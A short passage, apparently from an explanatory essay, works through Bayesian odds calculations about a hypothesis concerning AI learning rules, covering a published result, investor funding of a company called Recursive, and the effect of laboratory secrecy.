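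$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{0.1}{0.9} \times \frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.56$$

Odds of 0.56 correspond to a probability of 36%. If 2028 ended without such a result, the likelihood ratio would be $0.5/0.9$, and the probability would fall from 10% to about 6%. If investors were 90% likely to fund a company like Recursive when $H$ is true and 70% likely when it is false, its $650 million in funding would raise the probability only from 10% to 12.5%.

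Secrecy weakens the evidence from both a published result and the absence of one. If laboratories hid their best learning rules, and this reduced the chance of a published result given $H$ from 50% to 20%, a positive result would raise the probability of $H$ to 18%, and the absence of one through the end of 2028 would lower it only to 9%.
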